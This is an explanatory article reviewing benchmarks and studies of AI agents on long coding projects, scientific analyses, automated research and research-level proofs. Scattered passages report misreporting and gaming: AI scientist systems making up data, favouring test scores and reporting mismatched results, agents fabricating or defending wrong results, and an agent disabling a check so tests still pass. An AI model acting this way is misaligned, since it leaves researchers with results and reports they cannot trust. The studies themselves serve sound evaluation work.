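Both prompts improved the code. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the programs generally kept deteriorating at about the same rate as before. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

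Lower initial erosion is still useful. At the average growth of 0.0264 per checkpoint, it would take about ten checkpoints to cancel an initial improvement of 0.28, and no problem here has more than eight. In a project with hundreds of changes, the growth rate matters far more than the initial level.

The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average and did not make the programs more correct. Under the anti-slop prompt, the number of checkpoints strictly solved fell from 29 to 18 for GPT 5.5 and from 21 to 18 for GPT 5.4, and did not change for GPT 5.3 Codex. The researchers list one run for each combination of model and prompt, so the drop of three could be chance. The drop of 11 is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single model.

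### Scores of newer models

Snorkel AI, a company that funds the benchmark, keeps a public leaderboard. On 21 November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* included several models released after the experiment, alongside GPT 5.5:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
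| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The best strict score has risen from 29 checkpoints to 32. Judging by other results on the leaderboard, a difference that small could be chance: Opus 5.5 solved 28 checkpoints at medium effort but only 25 at extra high, which cost four times as much. The core scores have risen somewhat more. Newer models more often get the main behaviour right, but they still miss hidden cases and older requirements about as often as before.

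Structure has changed less uniformly. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19, so leading models no longer all write more padded code than people do. The leaderboard doesn't list which prompt each run used, and an anti-slop prompt could account for some of the difference. Every model in the table still has erosion above the human average of 0.34. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion on the leaderboard and also the second-highest strict score, which fits the near-zero correlation between erosion and strict score.

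### The same tasks alone and in sequence

SlopCodeBench has no run in which the agent starts a late task from good code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first published as *EvoClaw*, provides one. The benchmark uses seven open-source projects, including scikit-learn, in five programming languages. For each project, the researchers used AI agents to help regroup the changes between two releases into milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality. The 98 scored milestones change an average of 570 lines in 27 files, and the researchers estimate that most would take a programmer one to three days.

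In the independent runs, an agent gets each milestone as a separate task and starts from the human developers' version of the project. In the continuous runs, the agent starts from the old release and keeps building on its own code. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted all the milestones it depends on, even if that work is wrong. Both settings use the same specifications and tests, so a difference in score cannot come from the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

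Two quantities go into the score. Recall is the share of the required new behaviour that the agent delivered. If a milestone has *R* tests that fail at the start and should pass at the end, and the agent gets *F* of them to pass, then

recall = *F* / *R*

Precision measures how much the agent broke along the way. If *B* tests that used to pass now fail, then

precision = (*F* + 1) / (*F* + *B* + 1)

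The 1s added to the numerator and denominator of precision avoid a division by zero when the agent changes nothing. The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone requires 20 tests to start passing, and the agent fixes 16 of them and breaks 15 others. Recall is 16/20 = 0.80, precision is (16 + 1)/(16 + 15 + 1) = 0.53, and the score is 0.64.

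An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 170 old ones has left more than 97% of the old tests intact. Its precision is still only 0.10 and its score 0.17, because precision in this sense does not measure the share of old features that still work. A single fault in a widely used function could break that many tests. A low score can therefore mean either that the program has a few serious faults or that most of it is broken.

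### From over 80% to 38%

Leading models scored above 80% in the independent runs. In the continuous runs, the highest score among 15 combinations of model and coding tool was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source tool OpenHands. The same model scored 36.3% in Claude Code. No combination fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. The newest models in these runs came out in early 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

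The largest fall was in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%. This may be partly because its developers test it so thoroughly. A scikit-learn milestone comes with 22,308 old tests on average, more than three times as many as in any other project, so one break in shared code can lower precision a great deal. The result is still uncomfortable for researchers, since scikit-learn is closer to what they use and write than the other projects are.

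The 80% score on independent milestones is partly a product of how the specifications were prepared. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed, and added the missing information, repeating this until the best models reached 80% to 90%. The score shows that the tasks are doable, but it should not be read as an estimate of how well agents handle single tasks in general.

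The annotators also replayed whole sequences to look for gaps in the specifications, but a specification that is sufficient for the human developers' code may still omit something needed for code that an agent has organised differently. Memorisation could also widen the difference between results on the real code and on the agent's own version. The projects are public, and a model that saw the real change in training can reuse it more easily on the real code. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain.

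Deng and colleagues added up the scores milestone by milestone. The total rose almost in a straight line in the independent runs, so the late tasks were about as doable as the early ones, but it flattened out in the continuous runs. There, milestones that came late or depended on a long chain of earlier ones scored worst, and agents completed hardly any beyond the first few.

### Old features break while new ones still arrive

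Plotting the same running totals separately for recall and precision shows that the loss comes from precision. Total recall kept rising almost linearly, especially for the stronger models, so agents were still adding new behaviour at a steady pace late in the sequence. Total precision levelled off for every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write features but failed to keep regressions from accumulating.

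That is broadly right, but recall suffered too. The highest recall in any continuous run was 56%. Because the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average score of 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, even with perfect precision. Agents working on their own earlier code therefore delivered less new behaviour than agents working on correct code, though they did not get steadily worse at it.

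A similar objection to the one about strict scoring applies here. A test that breaks at the third milestone and stays broken can count against many later ones, so some of the flattening is the same fault counted repeatedly. To examine this, Deng and colleagues traced error chains, following each test that went from passing to failing through later milestones until it passed again or the run ended.

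At each milestone, the study recorded whether each failure was new, inherited from earlier work, or repaired. It also recorded tests that did not run, for instance because the program no longer built. Inherited failures and tests that did not run made up a growing share of these events in the later parts of the runs. One would expect this pattern if a few early faults spread through everything that depends on them, and it is hard to explain by a steady supply of new mistakes.

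The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the agent's changes with the human developers' and classify the original fault in each chain. About 57% of all events belonged to chains that began with a logic error, where the agent changed the right part of the program but did so incorrectly. The rest belonged to chains that began with a missing component or an unnecessary change that broke something. The analysis covers only one agent, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and a single related model classified the faults, so the classifications are a rough guide at best.

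The way the agents worked seems to have affected their scores. Within each coding tool, models that spent more effort reading and searching the project tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and rarely ran tests. But more testing did not always mean a higher score, as Gemini 3.1 Pro tested a great deal and still scored below Opus 4.6. These are correlations among a dozen models, and a weaker model might both test badly and code badly.

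### Bad code or a long conversation

The two settings of SWE-Milestone differ in conversation history as well as starting code. In a continuous run, the agent carries one long, periodically condensed conversation from task to task. That history might make a model do worse, for example through self-conditioning, even if the code were fine.

A few observations count against this as the main cause. In the first half of the continuous runs, agents typically needed fewer turns per milestone than in isolation (median ratio about 0.83), apparently because they were already familiar with the project. The extra work of repairing errors outweighed that advantage only later. In the run that Deng and colleagues examined most closely, the amount of text in the context window rose and fell regularly and never grew uncontrollably.

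In SlopCodeBench, agents start each checkpoint with no memory of why they designed the program as they did, and only the files carry over. Structure still decays and core scores still fall, so long conversations cannot be the cause there. The lack of memory may handicap these agents, but projects also deteriorate in SWE-Milestone, where agents keep their conversation, at least in condensed form.

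Together, the experiments make inherited damage the most likely main cause of the decline, because SWE-Milestone holds the tasks constant and SlopCodeBench removes the conversation. An even cleaner test, which neither experiment includes, would give the same late task to two fresh agents, one starting with an earlier agent's code and the other with the human developers' code.

SWE-CI, another benchmark from 2026, also has agents work through a chain of changes to real projects. According to Deng and colleagues, its steps are much smaller, about 60 lines on average, and its agents can use the reference tests as they work. This setup assumes that a good test oracle exists. Deng and colleagues cite SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench for the view that agents take shortcuts that pass the current tests but leave technical debt.

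### What a reviewer might have caught

Nobody reviewed the agents' work in either experiment, so a project in which people read and reject changes could do much better. How much better depends on the kind of fault the agent leaves behind, and Deng and colleagues describe two cases with very different kinds of fault.

In Dubbo, a framework that lets programs call one another over a network, an agent had to make the software treat data streams differently from ordinary arguments. It wrote a sensible check but put it one step too early, so the component responsible for streams rejected them. Three existing tests failed as a result, so running the full test suite before accepting the change would have revealed the error.

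The other case is from Nushell, a command shell with its own small programming language. The agent had to make the language report an error when "break" appears outside a loop. The human developers added a check for this and exempted one known false alarm. The agent deleted the function that tells whether code is inside a loop, and switched the error off for every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". To notice the problem, a reviewer would have had to read the change and know that later work on the language would need the deleted function.

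## Controlled experiments: research code without a known answer

SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone score agents with tests that have known answers. Research code often has no known answer to test against, so a silent error can produce a surprising new number that looks like a discovery.

### A leak that looks like a discovery

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives a well-known example with 50 samples, half from each of two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. Each sample has 5,000 random measurements, called predictors. The predictors have no connection to the classes, so any method's true error rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

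An analyst keeps the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all 50 samples, then estimates the error by cross-validation. For example, the analyst might divide the samples into ten groups of five, train a classifier on nine groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. The estimated error averages about 3%.

With 50 samples, about one random predictor in fifty will by chance have a correlation with the labels stronger than 0.33 in either direction, so 5,000 predictors contain about 100 of them. The analyst found those 100 using the labels of every sample, including those later used for testing, so information leaked from the test data into the training. The correct procedure chooses the predictors again in each round, using only the 45 training samples, and gives an estimate near 50%.

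Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* give a more realistic example of the same mistake, in which a study with 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements selects the 20 most significant genes.

The only error in this analysis is the order of two steps, selection and cross-validation. Unlike the helper with the wrong sign, no function contains a wrong formula. The selection code correctly returns the strongest correlations and the cross-validation code correctly holds out each group, so both would pass their own tests. The wrong order is hard to notice when reading one file at a time.

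Suppose an agent writes the selection as the first script of a project and saves the 100 chosen predictors to a file that every later script loads. One table compares several classifiers, and all of them do far better than chance, so the result looks robust. Another table includes a rival method that selected its predictors correctly. Its error is 50%, so it appears to be 47 percentage points worse. A third table lists the 100 predictors, and a laboratory begins to study them.

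The later scripts contain no mistakes of their own, but fixing the first script does not fix them. Each round of cross-validation needs its own selection, so every script that loads the saved file has to change. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis would expose the leak, because the error would stay near 3%.

### Wrong results that look normal

When agents that analyse data fail, they often give no visible sign of it. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which an agent called DS-STAR scored zero on data-analysis tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem. One such result was a well-formed 25-row table in which the rows were matched incorrectly. The 69.8% is a share of failed runs, so it does not measure how often the agent fails.

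*DARE* (2026) gives an error rate for all runs, which were statistical analyses in the programming language R. Agents got 378 of 1,000 runs wrong, even with a tool that found suitable R functions for them. In 322 of those 378, they reported a wrong value, count, shape or selection. Without the tool, one model gave an interval of about −137 to 435 for a variance component. A statistician would question that interval because a variance cannot be negative, but could easily miss an equally wrong interval of, say, 100 to 200.

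As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be silent. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), models wrote programs to solve quantum problems and revised them based on what happened when they ran. Weaker models mostly wrote code that didn't run or that misused software libraries. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds of revision, because running a program exposes these faults more readily than it exposes a wrong method. The results suggest that the main difficulty for more capable models is getting the science right.

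Agents are also poor at noticing suspicious results. In *PRBench* (2026), which has agents reproduce physics papers, they almost never traced an odd output back to its cause. They typically accepted it, and in the worst cases they fabricated results. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations that combine several physical processes, describes agents that defended a wrong result with sophisticated, consistent arguments. When prompted further, they added more justification and did not correct the physics.

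### Engineering code and the tests agents write for it

To measure how often scientific code is wrong, experimenters need reference solutions that they can hide from the models. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) used such solutions to test 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. Each model tried each task five times, without running its code. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 87.1% of attempts, and the weakest in 32.9%.

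Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. In the simpler of two agent setups, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. A benchmark can identify the correct attempt by comparing it with the reference, but a researcher whose three programs disagree has no reference, and one who runs the agent only once won't see the disagreement.

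The agents submitted 249 wrong programs, often after their own checks had passed. In 73.1% of the 249 cases, the agent's tests covered too few conditions, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program, so they were not an independent check. These categories overlap. Language models classified the failures, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 programs, so the percentages are approximate.

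Models that write good code do not always write good tests. Only 49.9% of Fable 5.1's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Hamdi and colleagues then paired these two models, with one writing the program and the other testing it without seeing the source code. At best, the chance that all three attempts were right rose to 88.8%. But the single-agent runs had used neither model, so some of the improvement may come from using stronger models.

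Published error rates can also be too high, because reference solutions contain mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an expert audit of SciCode, another scientific programming benchmark. The audit found contradictory instructions, reference answers that could not be reproduced, and tolerances so tight that they rejected correct solutions.

### Audits of AI scientist systems

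Some systems automate an entire study, from the idea through the experiments to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To keep the systems from relying on memorised results, the researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

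To detect leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would be a warning sign. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above this limit in 5 of its 20 runs, and in four of those it reported an accuracy above 97%. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers sometimes omitted this.

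Both systems also favoured experiments with good test scores. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left the rest unchanged. A system that ignored test scores, as it should, would have made the same choices. The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% afterward. It never chose the bottom-ranked experiment before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterward. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% afterward.

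Choosing a method by its test score creates the same problem as choosing predictors before cross-validation, because the test data help select the result they are supposed to check. If 20 methods all guess at random between two classes on a test set of 100 examples, the best will score about 59% on average. In a paper that reports only that method, it will appear to do better than chance.

There was less evidence of other bad practices. The systems did not systematically report whichever metric made them look better, but their choices were often arbitrary. When the instructions listed two equally valid metrics, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its data sets from the easiest of five difficulty levels, but 47% when the instructions included the best earlier score on each data set.

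Readers of the finished paper have little chance of finding such problems. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them in projects, half of which contained the problem in question. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the code and the logs of the whole process. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of such systems release code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records that would let an outsider retrace a run.

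*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) found more basic failures in the original AI Scientist, run with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment tested a variant of cross-validation that saves energy by using fewer rounds. The plan was to test two, three, four and five rounds, but the system left the number at two and did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The variant then appeared to perform better than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues recognised as impossible because the variant can only save energy. A reader who didn't know the method could have taken the result for a real finding.

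More recent audits, run by developers of competing systems, still find mismatches between papers and code. *ScientistOne* (2026) found that the scores reported by The AI Scientist v2 matched its code in only 5 of 12 papers. In four of the seven mismatches, the model that wrote the paper had taken the most favourable score from one stage of the experiment and presented the code from another. The developers' own system matched in all 12. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also rated their own system best in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, but 3.6% to 16.7% of that system's claims did not match their sources, code or experiments.

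### Working experiments, rejected papers

Even when the code works, the experiments may not support the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus rented processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

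The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and they produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

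In the second project, the agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within the first 14 hours, after small tests on artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no detector of the requested kind could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent spent most of the remaining days adding checks and caveats to the negative result. Nobody has shown that the dropped approaches would have worked, but dropping them affected everything the agent did afterward, much as a fault in a shared function affects the code that calls it. Even if the agent ran every later experiment correctly, it would still lack the evidence it had failed to collect earlier.

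The agents did catch some errors. Five times, a secondary agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time. In the second project, repeating the experiment on another model seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues read all the code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, although a search for deception does not prove that the code was correct. One agent wrote a single script that reproduced every number in its paper, but its files were scattered across many folders and had few reusable parts.

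Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI research will soon be automated. A second attempt at the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, had similar problems, but newer models could do better.

### Results that agents do reproduce

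Agents do much better when somebody has already obtained the result and published working code. Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks with the original data and code, and both reproduced a large share of the findings. On some tasks that were impossible because data were missing, giving the agents the published paper, with its results, biased their answers.

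*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have also effectively solved CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning the released code of published papers. In engineering, *False Summit and Silent Drift* cites success rates of 80% to 93% for agents that set up simulations, mostly of a single physical process. Some of the finite element tasks were easy for current models. Fourteen of the 15 models wrote one of the mesh-generating programs correctly in all five attempts.

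A researcher can reasonably use agents to rerun and check published work, comparing the output with the published numbers. Success at this is weaker evidence of how well agents handle new analyses, which have no published numbers to compare against.

### Whether larger projects fail more often

In *RECLAIM*, agents tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The most successful agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced the result for 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained models, 27% of those where it had to train the model itself, and 12% of those where it had to write the code. These groups contain different papers, which may differ in difficulty. The four models tested did not include the strongest available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing time does not explain the failures. The most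 common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, came closer to isolating the amount of work. They took the code of four papers, removed between one and five functions, and had agents rewrite them from the paper's description. An attempt passed if every test experiment gave a result within 5% of the original. Under the compounding baseline, the pass rate with two functions missing should be roughly the square of the rate with one missing:

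| Model | One function missing | Baseline prediction for two | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

Independent mistakes would produce most of the fall, which Kim and colleagues describe as precipitous. The measured rates are all somewhat lower than independence predicts. Mistakes may make one another more likely, but with at most 100 attempts per setting, the difference could also be chance. The agents' limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and one dollar did not rise with the number of missing functions, so the agents could spend less effort on each function when more were missing. These models are also much weaker than current ones.

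The experiment varied how much of a program the agent had to write but kept the program the same size. Some of the finite element tasks similarly come in versions that supply all, some or none of up to 13 helper functions. ResearchCodeBench, RECODE-H and SciReplicate-Bench also test whether models can turn a method from a paper into code. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. Each task requires a single function or method, so the benchmark cannot show what happens as a project grows.

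None of these experiments isolates the effect of project size. Doing so would require keeping the research question and the agent fixed while varying how many analyses build on one another. The experimenters would also need to know the right answer and hide it from the agent. They could do this with artificial data, as in the textbook example, where the true error rate is 50% because the predictors are random.

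## Expert grading: where machine-written proofs go wrong

A mathematician can judge a proof by reading it, even without knowing the right answer beforehand. Proofs have to meet a stricter standard than programs, because a program with a faulty function can still give correct results when it does not use that function, while a proof with one false step does not establish its theorem. The theorem may still be true, and somebody may be able to repair the step, so an expert who finds an error has to judge whether it is fatal.

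Two gaps in a proof can look alike on the page even though only one of them can be filled. Suppose a proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* covers even *n* and then states that the other case is similar. Any reader can fill this gap in a line, because if *n* is odd then so is *n*², and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Now suppose a proof that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upward checks that the values up to *n* = 39 are prime and then states that the other cases are similar. Nobody can fill this gap, because at *n* = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An error can also be impossible to repair when the theorem is true, if the chosen method cannot prove it.

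### Research questions graded by referees

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians give AI systems questions from their own work whose answers they have not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten in February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the public models GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also published attempts by an unreleased model, and at different times considered five or six of them likely to be correct. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, so the count is weak evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds.

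For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran and graded everything themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems did on ten new questions, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per question. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft and check a proof. ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on the same OpenAI model, and Momus relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written them.

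Referees could choose from four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. Minor revisions meant a few errors that an author could readily correct, major revisions meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix, and rejection meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. In doubtful cases, the organisers asked referees to treat an error as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair. A correct proof with poor citations or writing could also get minor revisions, but nothing lower.

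| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions. ProofCouncil has only nine proofs because it lost one to server errors at OpenAI. Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run. Without Momus, 16 of 29 passed.

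Graders rejected 19 of the 22 failed proofs and asked for major revisions to the other three, so most failures were fatal. Some were still easy to notice, because in at least five of the rejected submissions the system wrote that its solution was incomplete, which alerts a reader as a program's error message would.

Whether an error is repairable or fatal is a matter of judgement. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8, on abstract structures called matroids, relied on a statement that it wrongly described as a fact from the literature. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for ways to prove it, but they agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the proof.

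The pass rate applies to deliberately difficult questions. The organisers had tried the candidate questions on several public models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those models solved none of the final ten. The systems tended to do best when the literature contained something similar. Three solved problem 2, on idealised paper Möbius bands, by adapting the question setter's published proof of a related theorem. But ProofCouncil's flawless proof for problem 5, on a randomly perturbed heat equation, used a new approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution.

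### Four months later

In October 2026, the third batch tested newer systems on ten new questions with known proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a question without an answer scored zero, so a system could lose points by submitting a wrong proof. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains, the threshold for a correct proof, a score of 0.5, still allowed minor errors that were easy to fix. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives all five scores:

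| System | Models | Correct proofs out of ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

OpenAI's model had five correct proofs in June and seven in October, and ProofCouncil went from six out of nine to nine out of ten. The questions and the scoring changed between the rounds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's October run cost $36, down from $117 in June, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, down from about $3,200.

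ProofCouncil and MerLean are both harnesses built on GPT-6 Astra, but one did better than the model alone and the other did worse. Siege submitted proofs for only five of the ten questions, and three were correct. Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Siege's proofs were therefore no more reliable than Astra's, even though it held back half its answers, but five proofs are too few for a firm comparison.

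### Recurring errors

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures in the first batch into types, using comments by the mathematicians who set the questions. Referees found many of the same errors in the second batch.

One common error is an unsupported inference, in which the stated reason is too weak for the conclusion. It was the most frequent logical error in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four models could prove guarantees for robot route-planning algorithms. In one example, a model takes a known result to mean that every segment of a route covers at least a certain number of new map cells, and then adds up these minimums. If the segments overlap, the sum counts some cells twice. The inference can be repaired if the segments turn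 out not to overlap, or if a weaker bound is enough for the theorem.

Errors in citing earlier theorems range from trivial to fatal. Problem 4 of the second batch was to prove an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the question. The paper contains no such statement, and the proof depends entirely on it. On problem 2, the same model credited a construction to the wrong paper, but the correct source exists, so replacing the reference repairs the proof.

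A misquoted theorem can be harder to spot than an invented one. For problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a negligible set of points. The main difficulty of the problem was ruling out those exceptions. The model presented its proof as complete, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

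A model can also drop a hypothesis midway through a proof. Many proofs about routes replace a detour from A through B to C with the direct trip from A to C. This never makes the route longer if the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct trip is no longer than a detour. Tolls can break this rule. If the toll is 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 10 from A to C, the shortcut raises the total from 2 to 10. Yang and colleagues found models assuming conditions of this kind when the problem did not guarantee them. Momus made a comparable mistake on problem 2 when it applied a theorem about maps that preserve lengths to maps that change them.

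Sometimes the model proves a different statement from the one it was given. One question in the first batch asked for a Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state, with a given long-run distribution. The question ruled out chains whose rules already use that distribution, because those are easy to build, but a model built one anyway. In other runs, it replaced the polynomials in the question with a better-known kind. Every step of such a proof may be valid, so a reader who checks only the steps will miss the problem. In early 2026, Google DeepMind gave correct answers to a different question their own category in its screening of several hundred problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

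Perhaps the most awkward error for a reader is a hard step presented as obvious. Another first-batch question asked whether two probability distributions for a random field in three-dimensional space are equivalent, which roughly means that the same events are impossible under both. The correct answer is no. In a later test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that one of them is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood distribution and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, although the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

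Banerjee and Bhattacharjee ran that test on eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than those in the later rounds. They confirmed no invented citations, but every proof contained at least one unproved claim that the argument needed. An automated search for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" led to such a claim in only four of the eight. In the other four, the model had applied a real theorem or formula outside the conditions under which it holds, with no wording that might alert a reader. The two researchers audited the proofs themselves, without outside experts.

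Proofs from stronger systems have a similar flaw. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the second-batch proofs tended to explain routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult steps. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for problem 8 was clearly written, but it covered the crucial step with one vague paragraph and citations to important works irrelevant to the claim. A reader with limited time should therefore check the least-explained steps most closely, though this is difficult for someone who can't tell which steps are hard.

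Finally, correct pieces may not fit together. On a first-batch question about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, the model correctly proved that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, but never checked that these local smoothings agree where their regions overlap. The data leak in the textbook example was the same kind of error. A longer proof usually has more pieces that must fit together, so there are more places where this kind of gap can occur.

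A flawed proof often contains more than one error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counted 24 distinct errors in 13 flawed proofs from the second batch, excluding one system whose proofs each had many errors. A researcher who fixes the first error may therefore still have an invalid proof.

### Correct proofs that are hard to use

The organisers told referees to weigh correctness most heavily, so a passing verdict is weak evidence that other mathematicians can learn from the proof or extend it. The UCLA harness correctly proved that the answer to problem 7, a topology question, is no, but the referees agreed that the write-up was far too long to meet publication standards. One noted that it relied throughout on a term it never defined. Another proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's for problem 6, was flawless, but one referee described it as the known human strategy "with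 the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

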